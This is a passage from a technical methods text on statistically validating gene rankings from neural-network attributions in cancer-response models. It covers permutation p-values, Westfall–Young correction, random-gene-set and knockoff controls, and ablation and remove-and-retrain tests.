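The formula follows from treating the real result as one more shuffle. If the gene has no link to response, its real score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance of finding at most *b* scores above it is (b + 1)/(m + 1). Many programs compute b/m instead, which can give a p-value of zero. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) show that b/m produces false positives 9.5% of the time with 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold. They also show that with 1,000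 shuffles of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes get a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any link to the outcome, and these remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. The (b + 1)/(m + 1) formula is slightly too cautious when the random draws may repeat a shuffle, but the error is tiny for a cohort of hundreds.

Testing thousands of genes, like testing thousands of pathways, requires a stricter threshold. The **Bonferroni correction** divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive, the familywise error rate, at or below 5%. Here the threshold becomes

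0.05/15,000 = 1/300,000

The smallest p-value that *m* shuffles can produce is 1/(m + 1), so no gene could pass with fewer than 299,999 shuffles. If retraining the model after each shuffle takes ten minutes, one computer would need 5.7 years to run them all.

A method that Westfall and Young published in 1993 controls the same error with far fewer. In each shuffle, the researcher records only the largest score that any gene receives. Each gene's adjusted p-value is then

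p = (number of shuffles whose largest score is at least the gene's real score + 1)/(m + 1)

With 999 shuffles, a gene passes at 5% if the largest score matches or exceeds its own in at most 49 of them. If no gene is linked to response, the largest real score is one more draw from the same distribution, so it lands among the top 50 of 1,000 only 5% of the time. If it doesn't pass, no other gene does. The 999 retrainings would take about a week, and they would be enough for 15,000 genes or 150,000.

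The method also accounts for co-expression. Bonferroni counts a thousand genes that rise and fall together as a thousand separate chances of a false positive, but the largest score in each shuffle reflects how many separate chances there really are. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall--Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, under certain conditions, the method's threshold approaches the best possible single threshold as the sample grows.

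Genes whose scores vary widely by chance can mask high scores in other genes. If one gene's shuffled scores have a standard deviation of 10 and another's have a standard deviation of 1, most of the largest shuffled scores will come from the first gene. A real score of 8 would be extraordinary for the second gene but could still fail the test. One remedy is to divide each gene's scores by their standard deviation across the real and shuffled runs combined before finding the largest scores.

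Dividing by a separate standard deviation in each run is riskier. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a study of the internal features of language models, found that standardised differences were larger with shuffled labels than with real ones, because the divisor in the shuffled runs was mostly noise. Without that division, the largest real difference was 31.55, while the largest difference in each shuffle averaged 1.43. None of the 200 shuffles reached the real value, so p = 1/201.

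Researchers who can tolerate a few false positives often instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected genes. The usual procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, still needs many shuffles. With 999 shuffles, a gene's p-value can't be lower than 0.001. When 15,000 genes are tested at a 5% false discovery rate, that p-value is low enough only if at least 300 genes reach it.

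When the scores come from a network, the 5% guarantee for all these p-values strictly covers only the case in which no gene is linked to response, because shuffling the labels breaks every gene's link at once. In ordinary gene-by-gene tests, the guarantee extends to the unrelated genes even when others are related, because each test uses only one gene's data. But a network's score for one gene depends on all the others. Once the model has found a real signal in some genes, it may also rely on a suppressor, an unrelated gene that helps cancel noise in the others, which then gets a score it would not get in any shuffled run. Testing each gene's expression directly against response avoids this problem and takes so little computation that even 300,000 shuffles are practical.

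### Untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights, so its scores reflect only the patients' profiles, the baseline and the network's design. This null takes little compute because it involves no training. The researcher can draw new weights a hundred times, score the same patients with each network, and see how closely the resulting rankings resemble the trained network's.

IG particularly needs this check. In the ChemProbe study, IG scores resembled those from an untrained copy of the model. Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to recognise photographs and replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards. The IG map of a bird still showed the bird's outline after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Pixel rankings by absolute score also stayed similar to the original, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost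 as soon as the top layers were random. In a gene ranking, genes far from the baseline could persist in the same way as the bird's outline, so absolute averages are more prone to this error than signed ones.

Passing this check is only weak evidence that a ranking reflects treatment response. A model that has memorised shuffled labels also ranks genes differently from an untrained one, although those labels carry no information about response. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the untrained-network and shuffled-label checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task.

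For a model trained in two stages, a better control is to keep the pretrained weights and randomise only the classifier. A pretrained COMPASS already encodes which genes tend to occur together in tumours, and this alone could produce a ranking that looks biologically plausible. A ranking that beats this control depends on what the model learned from patients' outcomes.

Another control, for models built around named pathways, is to shuffle the wiring. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* describes networks wired according to known signalling routes, including one for the T-cell receptor. Versions with shuffled connections predicted less well, but their top units were about as rich in known regulators of T-cell signalling as those of the real network. On this measure, the real network ranked among the best only after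 a correction for the effect of the wiring. An equivalent test for COMPASS would reassign genes at random among its 132 signatures and check whether the highest-ranked concepts still made biological sense.

### Random gene sets

Researchers often defend a gene list by showing that it predicts patients' outcomes. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) asked how often a list with no rationale would do the same. They began with three lists unconnected with cancer: genes whose expression changes in blood cells when people laugh after a meal, genes whose expression changes in the brains of mice defeated by other mice, and genes that indicate where on the body a skin cell came from. All three were significantly associated with survival among 295 breast cancer patients.

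When 47 published breast cancer signatures were each compared with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size, 28 did not predict survival significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significantly associated with survival (p < 0.05), as were 26% of single genes.

Cell division explains most of this. Venet and colleagues built an index from the 131 genes that most closely follow *PCNA*, a marker of dividing cells, in normal tissue. Fast-growing tumours tend to be more dangerous, and 58% of all the genes measured correlated with the index, so a random set of genes usually includes some that reflect cell division. When they adjusted every gene's expression for the index, the published and random signatures lost almost all of their association with survival. Adjusting for the index after shuffling it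 among patients had no such effect, so the adjustment procedure alone did not cause the loss.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* points out that a real signature predicts a direction, whereas the random sets counted as successes whether high expression meant longer or shorter survival. Requiring a direction would roughly halve the 90% success rate, which would still be far above the 2.5% expected by chance. The paper also argues that a random set that works in one cohort will fail in others. That doesn't fit breast cancer very well, because Venet and colleagues repeated the analysis in another cohort, and at most 40% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets in any version of the analysis.

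Random gene signatures seem to predict outcome only rarely in pancreatic cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a test of more than five million random signatures. Only 1,138 were significant in each of three cohorts, and none remained significant in a fourth after correction for multiple testing. How well random genes perform appears to depend on whether one process dominates gene expression in the cancer being studied.

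In checkpoint inhibitor data, random gene lists could easily predict response by tracking the number of T cells in the tumour, just as they can predict outcome in breast cancer by tracking cell division. If a top-50 list predicts response, the researcher should therefore draw perhaps 1,000 random lists of 50 from the model's inputs and count how many do at least as well. The same formula, (b + 1)/(m + 1), gives the p-value. The comparison needs patients whose data were not used to choose the top-50 list, since that list would otherwise have an advantage over the random ones. Repeating the comparison after adjusting for T-cell content would show whether the list contains any further information about response.

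Random sets should also resemble the real list in ways that could affect the result. To match on expression, the researcher bins genes by average level and replaces each top gene with a random one from the same bin. Ideally, the random sets match the real list on co-expression too. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) controlled for co-expression when testing whether models' internal representations of genes reflect known regulation. It grouped gene pairs by how strongly they were co-expressed and how many neighbours they had, then shuffled the regulatory links only within each group. The study describes the choice of null as one of its most consequential decisions.

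### A test with several controls

Grundy (2026) compared several of these nulls in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*. The paper's model uses the expression of 60,660 genes to classify samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas into 33 tumour types, with 93.1% accuracy on test samples. Grundy ranked genes for each tumour type and checked the top ones for overlap with published sets of genes whose expression changes when researchers perturb cells.

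Gradient times input identified well-known tissue markers, including *KLK3* for the prostate and *ALB* for the liver. It gave 54 significant associations with the published sets at a false discovery rate of 5%, compared with an average of 14.9 for random gene sets matched on expression and none for the plain gradient.

The 14.9 for random sets is itself a warning, because a standard enrichment test that worked as intended would seldom find anything in them. The nominal 5% was far too optimistic for genes at these expression levels. Beating the random sets wasn't conclusive either. Ranking genes by their mean expression, with no model at all, also gave significant associations above the level of the random sets, as did scores from untrained networks. The associations even matched the tissue, which is unsurprising because the most active genes in a liver tumour are largely liver genes.

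A test of the model itself separated the rankings better. Grundy replaced the top ten genes for each tumour type and measured the fall in the classification margin, which is how far the model's logit for one tumour type exceeds its logits for the others.

| Source of the ten genes | Fall in margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| IG on the trained model | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input on the trained model | 28.6 |
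| Untrained network | 19.9 |
| Mean expression | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient | less than 1 |
| Random genes matched on expression | less than 1 |

The trained model's scores identified genes that it relies on more heavily. But genes chosen by an untrained network produced about two thirds of the effect, so comparing only against random genes would have greatly exaggerated what IG added. The matching may also have been loose for the most active genes, because few are as active as *ALB* is in the liver.

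The selected genes were also unstable. The Jaccard index averaged 0.20 between model configurations and 0.23 between random starting weights. This index divides the number of genes two lists share by the number that appear in either, so two lists of equal length with an index of 0.20 share a third of their genes. Grundy concludes that enrichment alone can't show that an explanation reflects the classifier, and that the recovered sets mostly reflect the tissue of origin rather than cancer. Response is a much weaker signal than tissue type, so expression level could well account for even more of a ranking from a response model.

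### Shuffling one column

To test a single input, the researcher shuffles its values among patients, leaves the other data unchanged, retrains the model and recomputes the scores. The shuffled values can't carry information about response, so the input's new score is what a meaningless input with the same range of values would get.

González (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, used this control on models for designing cancer vaccines. The models predict which mutant fragments of tumour protein (peptides) will provoke T cells. The data covered 199 peptides, each with seven descriptors, including the name of its source gene and the version of HLA, the molecule that displays it to T cells. González trained twelve types of model and used SHAP to estimate how much each descriptor contributed to their predictions.

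The models disagreed on how much the gene name mattered. In five of them, including a neural network and three linear models, it accounted for 68.7% to 81.7% of the total attribution. In models built from decision trees, it accounted for at most 3.7%, and HLA ranked first. A reader who saw only the neural network's attributions would have concluded that the source gene largely determines whether a peptide provokes an immune response.

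The 199 peptides came from 173 genes, so most gene names appeared only once. A model with a separate weight for each name could use it to memorise the answer for that peptide. González shuffled the gene names, HLA versions and tumour types among the peptides and retrained the models. In four of the five models, the real names received about the same share of importance as the shuffled ones, with real-to-shuffled ratios of 0.98 to 1.04. The ratio for the fifth, a support vector machine, was 1.45, but its shuffled runs varied so little that González draws no conclusion from it. In the tree models, HLA's share was 2.3 to 4.3 times its shuffled share. Retraining without the gene names barely changed accuracy, which also suggests that the names carried little useful information.

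The control has weaknesses. Five shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/6, so the ratios are only descriptive. The control can also miss a useful input. In the linear model with the best accuracy, not even HLA beat its shuffled version, although that model did clearly worse when González removed HLA as well as the gene names. Noise from the gene names probably hid HLA's contribution, since the shares must add up to 100%. The SHAP scores also came from models trained on all 199 peptides, so they included whatever the models had memorised. Most gene names in a held-out group would have been new to the model, so scores computed on that group should have exposed the problem even without shuffling.

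Expression values are numeric, so a response model gives each gene one column instead of 173. But with 15,672 columns for 298 patients, the model still has many other ways to memorise patients. The control applies directly to categorical inputs such as hospital or cancer subtype, which some models combine with expression.

Shuffling a single gene's values among patients gives a null that is too easy to beat. Shuffling *GZMB* breaks its link to response and also its co-expression with *CD8A*. Even if *CD8A* carried all the information about response, a model with a ridge penalty would give the real *GZMB* part of the weight and the shuffled *GZMB* almost none. The real gene would then score well above its shuffled version without adding any information beyond *CD8A*.

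### Knockoff genes

A knockoff is an artificial gene that keeps the original gene's co-expression with the other genes but has no link of its own to response. It is generated from the expression data without using the response labels. *GRIP2* (Zou and Tian, 2026) sets out two conditions for using knockoffs.

- Exchanging any group of genes with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the expression values unchanged. The knockoff of *GZMB* therefore correlates with *CD8A* as strongly as *GZMB* does.
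- The statistic for each gene must change sign when the gene and its knockoff trade places. The gene's absolute score minus its knockoff's, W, satisfies this if the training procedure treats the two alike.

The researcher trains one model on the genes and knockoffs together, which for COMPASS's gene list would mean 31,344 inputs. If a gene adds nothing to the other genes, the model has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, and W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. For a threshold *t*, the estimated false discovery rate is

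(1 + number of genes with W ≤ −t)/(number of genes with W ≥ t)

The researcher picks the smallest *t* that brings this estimate down to the target. If 40 genes have W above *t* and 3 have W below −*t*, the estimate is (1 + 3)/40 = 10%. Because the numerator is at least 1, a 10% target selects either no genes or at least ten.

A gene that passes carries information about response that the other genes in the model lack. None of the other nulls can support a claim this strong, and the test filters out genes that merely accompany an informative one. But it can also miss real signals. If *CD8A* and *GZMB* had almost identical expression across patients, neither would add much to the other, and both could fail even if T cells strongly affected response. Testing a whole group of co-expressed genes against a group of knockoffs avoids this problem but doesn't identify which gene in the group matters.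 A suppressor can pass, since it adds information once the noisy gene is in the model.

Recent methods adapt knockoffs to neural networks. Zou and Tian average each input's first-layer weights over many penalty strengths and forms within one training run, so the result doesn't depend on a single finished model. Their method did well in simulations with 20,000 samples and 500 inputs, and recovered known drug-resistance mutations in HIV. In *DiffKnock*, Ge and Lu (2025) generate the knockoffs with a diffusion model and use a neural network's gradients to compare genes with their knockoffs. In mouse immune cells exposed to a bacterial molecule, they recovered known targets of NF-κB, a protein that switches on inflammatory genes.

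Good knockoffs are much harder to generate for a response cohort. 298 patients are too few to estimate the full co-expression pattern of 15,672 genes accurately, and bad knockoffs void the guarantee. Generating knockoffs requires no outcome data, so a researcher could learn the pattern from the 10,184 tumours used to pretrain COMPASS, provided the treated patients' tumours are similar to those. Reducing the genes to a few hundred groups first would also help.

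*The Holdout Randomization Test for Feature Selection in Black Box Models* (2018) describes a way to support the same claim with less computation. The researcher trains the model once, then repeatedly replaces one gene's values in unseen patients with random values typical of people whose other genes look the same. If the random values rarely give a prediction error as low as the real ones do, the gene adds information. In a drug-response study, 30 features outside the top ten by coefficient size passed at a false discovery rate of 20%. They included a mutation in *FLT3*, ranked 31st, and another feature ranked 401st, so a feature can have strong statistical support without ranking high.

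### Chance levels that differ between rankings

A score well above zero can still be close to what chance would give, and the chance level may differ between two results being compared. Han and Kim (2026) studied this problem in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, using models that predict whether a certain protein will bind to a DNA sequence. Each protein prefers a short pattern of DNA letters, called its motif. Han and Kim used IG to find the highest-scoring stretch of the sequence and measured how much of the known motif it covered.

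A motif of *L* letters placed at random in a window of *N* letters has an expected overlap of L/(N − L + 1) with any fixed stretch of the same length. In a window of 512 letters, that is 3.8% for the 19-letter motif of the protein CTCF and 2.0% for the 10-letter motif of MAX. Across 268 proteins, the chance level varied 3.6-fold because of motif length alone. Han and Kim therefore rescale the observed recovery *s* by its chance level π:

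corrected score = (s − π)/(1 − π)

The result is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect recovery. For five proteins, the chance level also accounts for where motifs tend to sit in the window.

| Protein | Recovery | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

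An earlier study presented CTCF and MAX as successes, GATA1 as a partial failure, and TBP and SP1 as near-complete failures. Han and Kim say that correcting for chance overturns this grouping. Their figures support a milder conclusion, because GATA1 was already ahead of MAX before the correction. The change came mainly from measuring recovery in newly trained models. The correction does show that the results for TBP and SP1 are no better than chance. IG may not be the cause, since both models gave random DNA a higher average score than real binding sites and evidently didn't rely on the motif.

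The same correction helps when comparing gene rankings from models with different panels. In the earlier example, 8 of the top 50 genes from a 1,000-gene immune panel belonged to a 100-gene interferon pathway. Suppose a second model uses 15,672 genes, including the same 100, and has 6 of them in its top 50. The pathway makes up 16% of the first model's list and 12% of the second's, but chance alone would give 10% and 0.6%. The corrected scores are 0.07 and 0.11, so the second model scores higher after correction.

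A corrected score measures how far a result is from chance, but not how often chance alone would produce a result that far away. Han and Kim therefore use their formula only to set the zero point, and leave significance testing to shuffled controls that preserve more of the data's structure. For the two gene lists, such a control would draw random gene sets from each model's own panel, matched on expression and co-expression.

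## Removing genes and measuring what the model loses

If a model relies on a gene, its predictions should change when that gene's value is missing. An ablation test removes the top-ranked genes and measures how the predictions change. But a network built for 15,672 inputs can't run on 15,622, so the researcher has to either substitute values for the 50 removed genes or train a new model without them. Substituting values tests what the existing model relies on, while retraining tests whether the remaining genes contain the same information as the removed ones.

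Many attribution methods also work by removing inputs. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 of them, including SHAP and LIME, in terms of three choices: how to remove an input, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results. An ablation test requires the same three choices.

### The procedure

1. Rank the genes using training patients only, and fix the list sizes in advance, such as 10, 50, 200 and 1,000.
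2. For each size, draw at least 100 random lists of the same length from the model's inputs, and another 100 that match the top genes on expression level.
3. In patients the model has not seen, replace the values of the genes on one list at a time. Do this after normalisation, because setting a very active gene to zero before calculating TPM would raise the values of all the others.
4. Record how much each patient's logit changes, and how much accuracy falls across patients. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a random responder gets a higher prediction than a random non-responder.
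5. Compare the loss from the top genes with the losses from both kinds of control list.

If a model has memorised noise in a gene, as some of González's vaccine models probably did with gene names, removing that gene changes the logits but may not change the AUC, or may even raise it. Genes picked by an untrained network are a useful third control, since removing them caused much of the same loss in Grundy's test.

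The test is partly circular if the substitute value is the IG baseline. In a linear model, setting a group of genes to their baseline values lowers the output by exactly the sum of their IG scores, so the genes with the largest positive scores always cause the largest fall. A deep network can fail the test, but repeating the test with a different substitute value still makes it more independent of the scores.

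### What to put in a gene's place

Suppose *CD8A* and *GZMB* have a correlation of 0.8 and follow a normal distribution, and a patient is two standard deviations above average in both. Among patients with that much *CD8A*, *GZMB* averages 1.6 standard deviations above its overall mean, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The table shows how far each substitute for *GZMB* falls below that 1.6 average, assuming zero expression lies four standard deviations below the overall mean.

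| Substitute for *GZMB* | Value entered | Distance below the expected 1.6, in units of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero expression | −4 | 9.3 |
| Training mean | 0 | 2.7 |
| A random patient's value | 0 on average | 2.7 on average |
| A draw conditional on *CD8A* | 1.6 on average | 0 on average |

Setting *GZMB* expression to zero produces a profile unlike any patient's. Replacing it with the mean or a random patient's value gives a level that is plausible for *GZMB* alone but unusual alongside so much *CD8A*. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that when inputs are correlated, such combinations can force the model to extrapolate.

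Extrapolation can produce large losses that don't reflect how a model behaves on real patients. Suppose two genes have equal values in every patient, and compare the models F = x₁ and F = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂). They agree on every patient, and both give 2 for a patient at (2, 2). Setting gene 2 to its mean of 0 leaves the first model's output at 2 but raises the second's to 22. The second model depends on the value entered for gene 2, but only for profiles that don't occur.

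A conditional draw replaces a gene's value with one that fits the patient's other genes, which avoids unrealistic profiles. However, it can hide how much the model relies on a gene. If a model uses only *GZMB*, F = x₂, replacing the patient's value with the mean lowers the output by 2, but a conditional draw lowers it by only 0.4 on average, because *CD8A* carries most of the same information. The conditional draw therefore measures what *GZMB* adds to the other genes. It is also hard to compute. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes the estimation as more complex and error-prone, and in a small cohort it is as difficult as generating good knockoffs.

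Covert and colleagues argue that conditional draws are the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. That is a good reason to use them for measuring how much information a gene carries. Substituting another patient's values, as in interventional SHAP, is better for measuring how much the model relies on the gene.

A sensible default for a response model is to replace the values of all the removed genes with those from one other patient with the same cancer type, then repeat this with many donors and average the results. Taking each gene from a different donor would also break the co-expression within the removed group. If replacing the genes with their means gives a very different loss from using donor values, unrealistic profiles may be responsible.

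### Deletion with retraining

If a fixed model performs worse after genes are removed, it may lack information it needs, or it may only be handling altered profiles badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated these explanations with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which they applied to networks that classify photographs. In each image, they replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting, and tested them on altered test images. They compared the results with those from replacing pixels chosen at random or by an edge detector, which doesn't use the trained network.

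On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original accuracy was 76.7%. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced the fixed network's accuracy to 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.5%. Most of the fixed network's loss therefore came from the images being unfamiliar, not from missing information.

In this benchmark, removing IG's top-ranked pixels reduced the accuracy of retrained networks less than removing random pixels did, at every removal level and in all three image collections. Squaring the scores before ranking made IG slightly better than random, so part of the problem was that pixels with strongly negative scores had ranked last. Removing the same pixels without retraining quickly lowered the original network's accuracy, so the benchmark result doesn't show that IG was wrong about that network.

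A small experiment in the same paper shows how both results can be right. Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 inputs, of which four carried a signal, and deliberately ranked the other 12 first. Removing those 12 quickly damaged a fixed linear model but did no harm after retraining. The fixed model relied on the 12 because all 16 inputs contained the same source of noise, so it could use the 12 as suppressors, to cancel noise in the other four. A retrained model could manage without them because the four informative inputs can cancel the noise among themselves. Hooker and colleagues instead conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a bad ranking.

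ROAR therefore reveals little about the original model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with an example that also works for genes. Suppose gene A fully determines response and gene B is irrelevant, and that some models rely on A while other, useless models rely on B. An accurate attribution method picks B for the useless models, but a model retrained without B predicts perfectly from A. A rule that always picks A reduces retrained accuracy to chance every time, so it gets a better ROAR score than the accurate method even though it uses no information about the model.

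They also found that retrained accuracy depends on the shape of the removed area. In bird photographs with half the pixels removed, accuracy was 71% if the pixels were scattered at random but 28% if they formed one random block. Blurring the attribution maps, which makes the removed areas more block-like, improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the model.

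Co-expressed genes, like neighbouring pixels, carry overlapping information, so a model can often use one in place of another. Removing 50 T-cell genes may therefore cause a larger loss than removing 50 genes from unrelated pathways, regardless of how good the ranking is. Retrained deletion needs control lists that match the top genes in both expression and co-expression, such as random groups of genes that are about as tightly correlated.

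ROAR removes different pixels from each image, but a gene test on a response model should remove the same genes from every patient. If the removed genes differed between patients, the pattern of substituted values could reveal what the original model had predicted, and the new model could learn from that pattern. Retraining also has to be repeated, because two runs on the same data can differ. Testing four list sizes, with 21 lists of each size and five runs per list, takes 420 trainings, or about three days at ten minutes each.

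### Necessary genes and sufficient genes

A set of genes is **sufficient** for a model's prediction if replacing all the other genes leaves the prediction about the same. It is **necessary** if replacing only the genes in the set makes the prediction fail.

A set of genes can be sufficient for a model's output without being necessary, and vice versa. Suppose a patient has x₁ = x₂ = 1, and removing a gene sets its value to 0. The model F = max(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 with either gene alone, so each gene is sufficient and neither is necessary. Removing genes one at a time from this model would suggest that neither matters. The model F = min(x₁, x₂) outputs 0 if either gene is removed, so each gene is necessary and neither is sufficient.

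Two measures summarise these properties for a whole ranking. Let f(x) be the predicted probability of a sample's true class and x̃ the profile after some genes have been replaced. The prediction gap is

gap = max(f(x) − f(x̃), 0)

The researcher removes genes step by step, plots the prediction gap against the share of genes removed, and takes the area under the curve. Removing the highest-ranked genes first gives the prediction gap on important features (PGI), which should be close to 1 for a good ranking. Removing the lowest-ranked genes first gives the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU), which should be close to 0.

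If a prediction stays at 1 until the researcher has removed a share *p* of the genes, then drops to 0, the area is 1 − *p*. In that case, a PGI of 0.95 means that the prediction fails once the top 5% of genes are removed, and a PGU of 0.003 means that the top 0.3% are enough to keep it at 1.

### Forty-nine genes that were sufficient but not necessary

Bontonou and colleagues gave an early demonstration with IG, using expression values for 16,335 genes in 9,680 tumours of 33 cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas. A logistic regression identified the cancer type with a balanced accuracy (the accuracy for each type, averaged over all 33) of 93.2%, and a small neural network reached 94.7%. The researchers removed a gene by setting its standardised value to zero, which is its average.

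For the logistic regression, the top 49 genes were reportedly sufficient for a prediction but not necessary, since predictions suffered only after about 817 genes were removed. The other genes evidently contained enough of the same information to make up for the loss of the top 49.

Both counts are approximate and come from multiplying rounded areas by the number of genes (0.003 × 16,335 = 49 and 0.05 × 16,335 = 817). The unrounded areas give 57 and 702. The same conversion for the neural network gives 322 and 707. Predictions usually fade gradually, so there is no exact point at which they fail. Each tumour also has its own ranking, so the 49 genes can differ between tumours and aren't a signature for all cancers.

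Bontonou and colleagues then kept random sets of genes and set the rest to zero. Any set of about 800 random genes gave good accuracy, even when the draw excluded the 800 most important genes. When they instead kept the top genes for each cancer type, 50 to 100 were enough. Genes from a ranking averaged over all tumours did less well. The genes selected with IG were therefore an efficient set, but many other sets also worked.

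#### Simulations with known pathways

Real tumours don't come with a list of the genes that IG should find, so the researchers simulated 9,900 samples with 15,000 genes and 33 classes. In each class, 37 pathways containing about 370 genes were more active than usual. For each sample, the simulation drew an activity level for every pathway, then produced RNA reads one at a time by picking a pathway according to its activity and a gene within that pathway. The expression levels of genes in the same pathway therefore rose and fell together.

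In the first simulation, no two classes shared an overactive pathway. The logistic regression was 99.5% accurate, but only 72% of its 370 top genes belonged to the true pathways. In the second, pathways could overlap, as real ones do. Accuracy was 99.9%, but the share of top genes in the true pathways fell to 43%. IG did far better than the roughly 2.5% expected by chance, but nearly perfect predictions did not guarantee that most of the top genes were right.

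The researchers then spread each gene's score over the genes that correlated with it. This raised the two figures to 100% and 96%, but the simulation suits the method unusually well because its genes correlate mainly when they share a pathway. In a biopsy, genes also correlate because they come from the same cell type. Spreading scores can help find a group of genes related to the outcome, but the scores then show less exactly which genes the model uses.

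#### Retraining on the lowest-ranked genes

The same group's follow-up, *A Comparative Analysis of Gene Expression Profiling* (Bontonou, Haget and colleagues, 2024), tested fixed and retrained models separately. The group trained several models to distinguish 1,092 breast tumours from 292 healthy samples using 14,373 genes. All were about 99% accurate, but they differed greatly in how many top genes they needed to sustain their predictions. Logistic regression needed about 70 with a lasso penalty and about 3,600 with a ridge penalty, while a neural network needed about 1,400.

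Removing all 1,400 of the neural network's sufficient genes did not disrupt its predictions, while removing a small share of the top genes disrupted the ridge model's. The number of genes that matter therefore depends on the model, even when the task and accuracy are the same.

Retraining made the redundancy clearer. A new neural network reached its best accuracy with only the ten top-ranked genes, but also with only the 100 lowest-ranked genes. A network also did better with genes chosen by ordinary statistical tests of expression than with genes chosen by its own IG scores. A researcher who only wants a short list of genes for a diagnostic test may not need attribution.

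### Why response is a harder target than cancer type

In the breast data, about 90% of genes differed significantly between tumours and healthy tissue, so almost any hundred genes would include many informative ones. Cancer type is similarly easy to predict because the tissue a tumour came from affects the activity of thousands of genes. Gene activity in a pretreatment biopsy probably differs much less between patients who respond to a checkpoint inhibitor and those who don't, and the response label is less clear-cut. The figures of 49, 817 and 800 genes therefore aren't a guide for response models.

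Genes could be more or less redundant for predicting response. If a model's predictions mostly reflect how many T cells a tumour contains, dozens of genes could replace one another, and retraining without the top 50 might not reduce performance. If response depends on a few genes with unusual behaviour, removing them could reduce performance substantially.

A loss is also much harder to measure when the original model is weak. Suppose a response model has an AUC of 0.65 in 298 patients, 30% of whom responded. The standard error is about 0.036, so the 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.72. Removing every useful gene would lower the AUC only to about 0.5, and a fall of 0.03 after removing 50 genes could easily be noise. Comparing the original and retrained models on the same patients reduces the noise, but the researcher should still report an interval for the difference. If the loss is not significant,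 there may have been too few patients to detect one.

Changes in the logits of a fixed model don't have this problem, since they don't depend on which patients responded. A small cohort can therefore be enough to measure quite precisely what a model relies on, but not to tell whether other genes contain the same information.

### Removing parts of the network

Researchers also use ablation to test claims about a network's internal parts. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, did this with Geneformer, a transformer trained on about 30 million cells. Each of its 18 layers has 18 attention heads, which set how much information each gene receives from the others. Some researchers read the attention weights as a map of which genes regulate which.

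Kendiukhov ranked all 324 of Geneformer's attention heads by how well their weights matched known links between regulators and targets. The main test used 280 experiments that each suppressed one gene in leukaemia cells. It measured how well the attention weights predicted which other genes would change, first with every head working (AUC 0.704) and then with some switched off.

| Heads switched off | Fall in AUC | p-value |
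|---|---|---|
| Top 10 "regulatory" | 0.0000 | 0.94 |
| Top 20 "regulatory" | 0.0003 | 0.60 |
| Top 50 "regulatory" | 0.0021 | 0.10 |
| 10 random | 0.0029 | 0.009 |
| 20 random | 0.0071 | < 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 random | 0.0002 | 0.35 |

Removing the heads that looked regulatory did not significantly worsen the model's predictions, but removing 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads make no causal contribution to these predictions and that the relevant computation is spread across the network.

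The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Switching off 50 random heads lowered performance less than switching off ten, so the effect seems to depend on which heads were drawn. Many random draws of each size would make a fairer control. The largest drop was also small, from 0.704 to 0.697.

The study may also have measured the effect too early in the network to detect the loss of some heads. The baseline AUC of 0.704 matches the score for attention weights in layer 13, which heads in later layers can't affect. Switching off every head in layer 14 left the AUC exactly the same, which is consistent with a measurement from layer 13. Known regulatory links matched attention best in layer 15, so some of the top-ranked heads were probably also too late in the network to affect the score. Kendiukhov did check that the interventions changed the network's internal state and final output, but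 this doesn't show that they could change the AUC.

The study has stronger evidence against interpreting attention as regulation. Variation in a gene's expression between cells predicted the changes with an AUC of 0.881, without any network, and adding attention weights to such simple measures didn't improve predictions. For a response model, the ablation results are mainly a reason to confirm that a removed part can affect the measured output, and to draw many sets of random controls.

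### Reading the two tests together

The table applies only if the researcher measured the loss of accuracy in unseen patients and compared it with the loss from removing matched control genes. None of the four outcomes shows that changing a gene's activity in a tumour would change the response to treatment.

| Loss in the fixed model | Loss after retraining | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The model relies on these genes, and the others don't fully replace them. Some may be suppressors. |
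| Large | Small | The model relies on these genes, but a new model can do about as well without them. An equally accurate model could produce a different ranking. |
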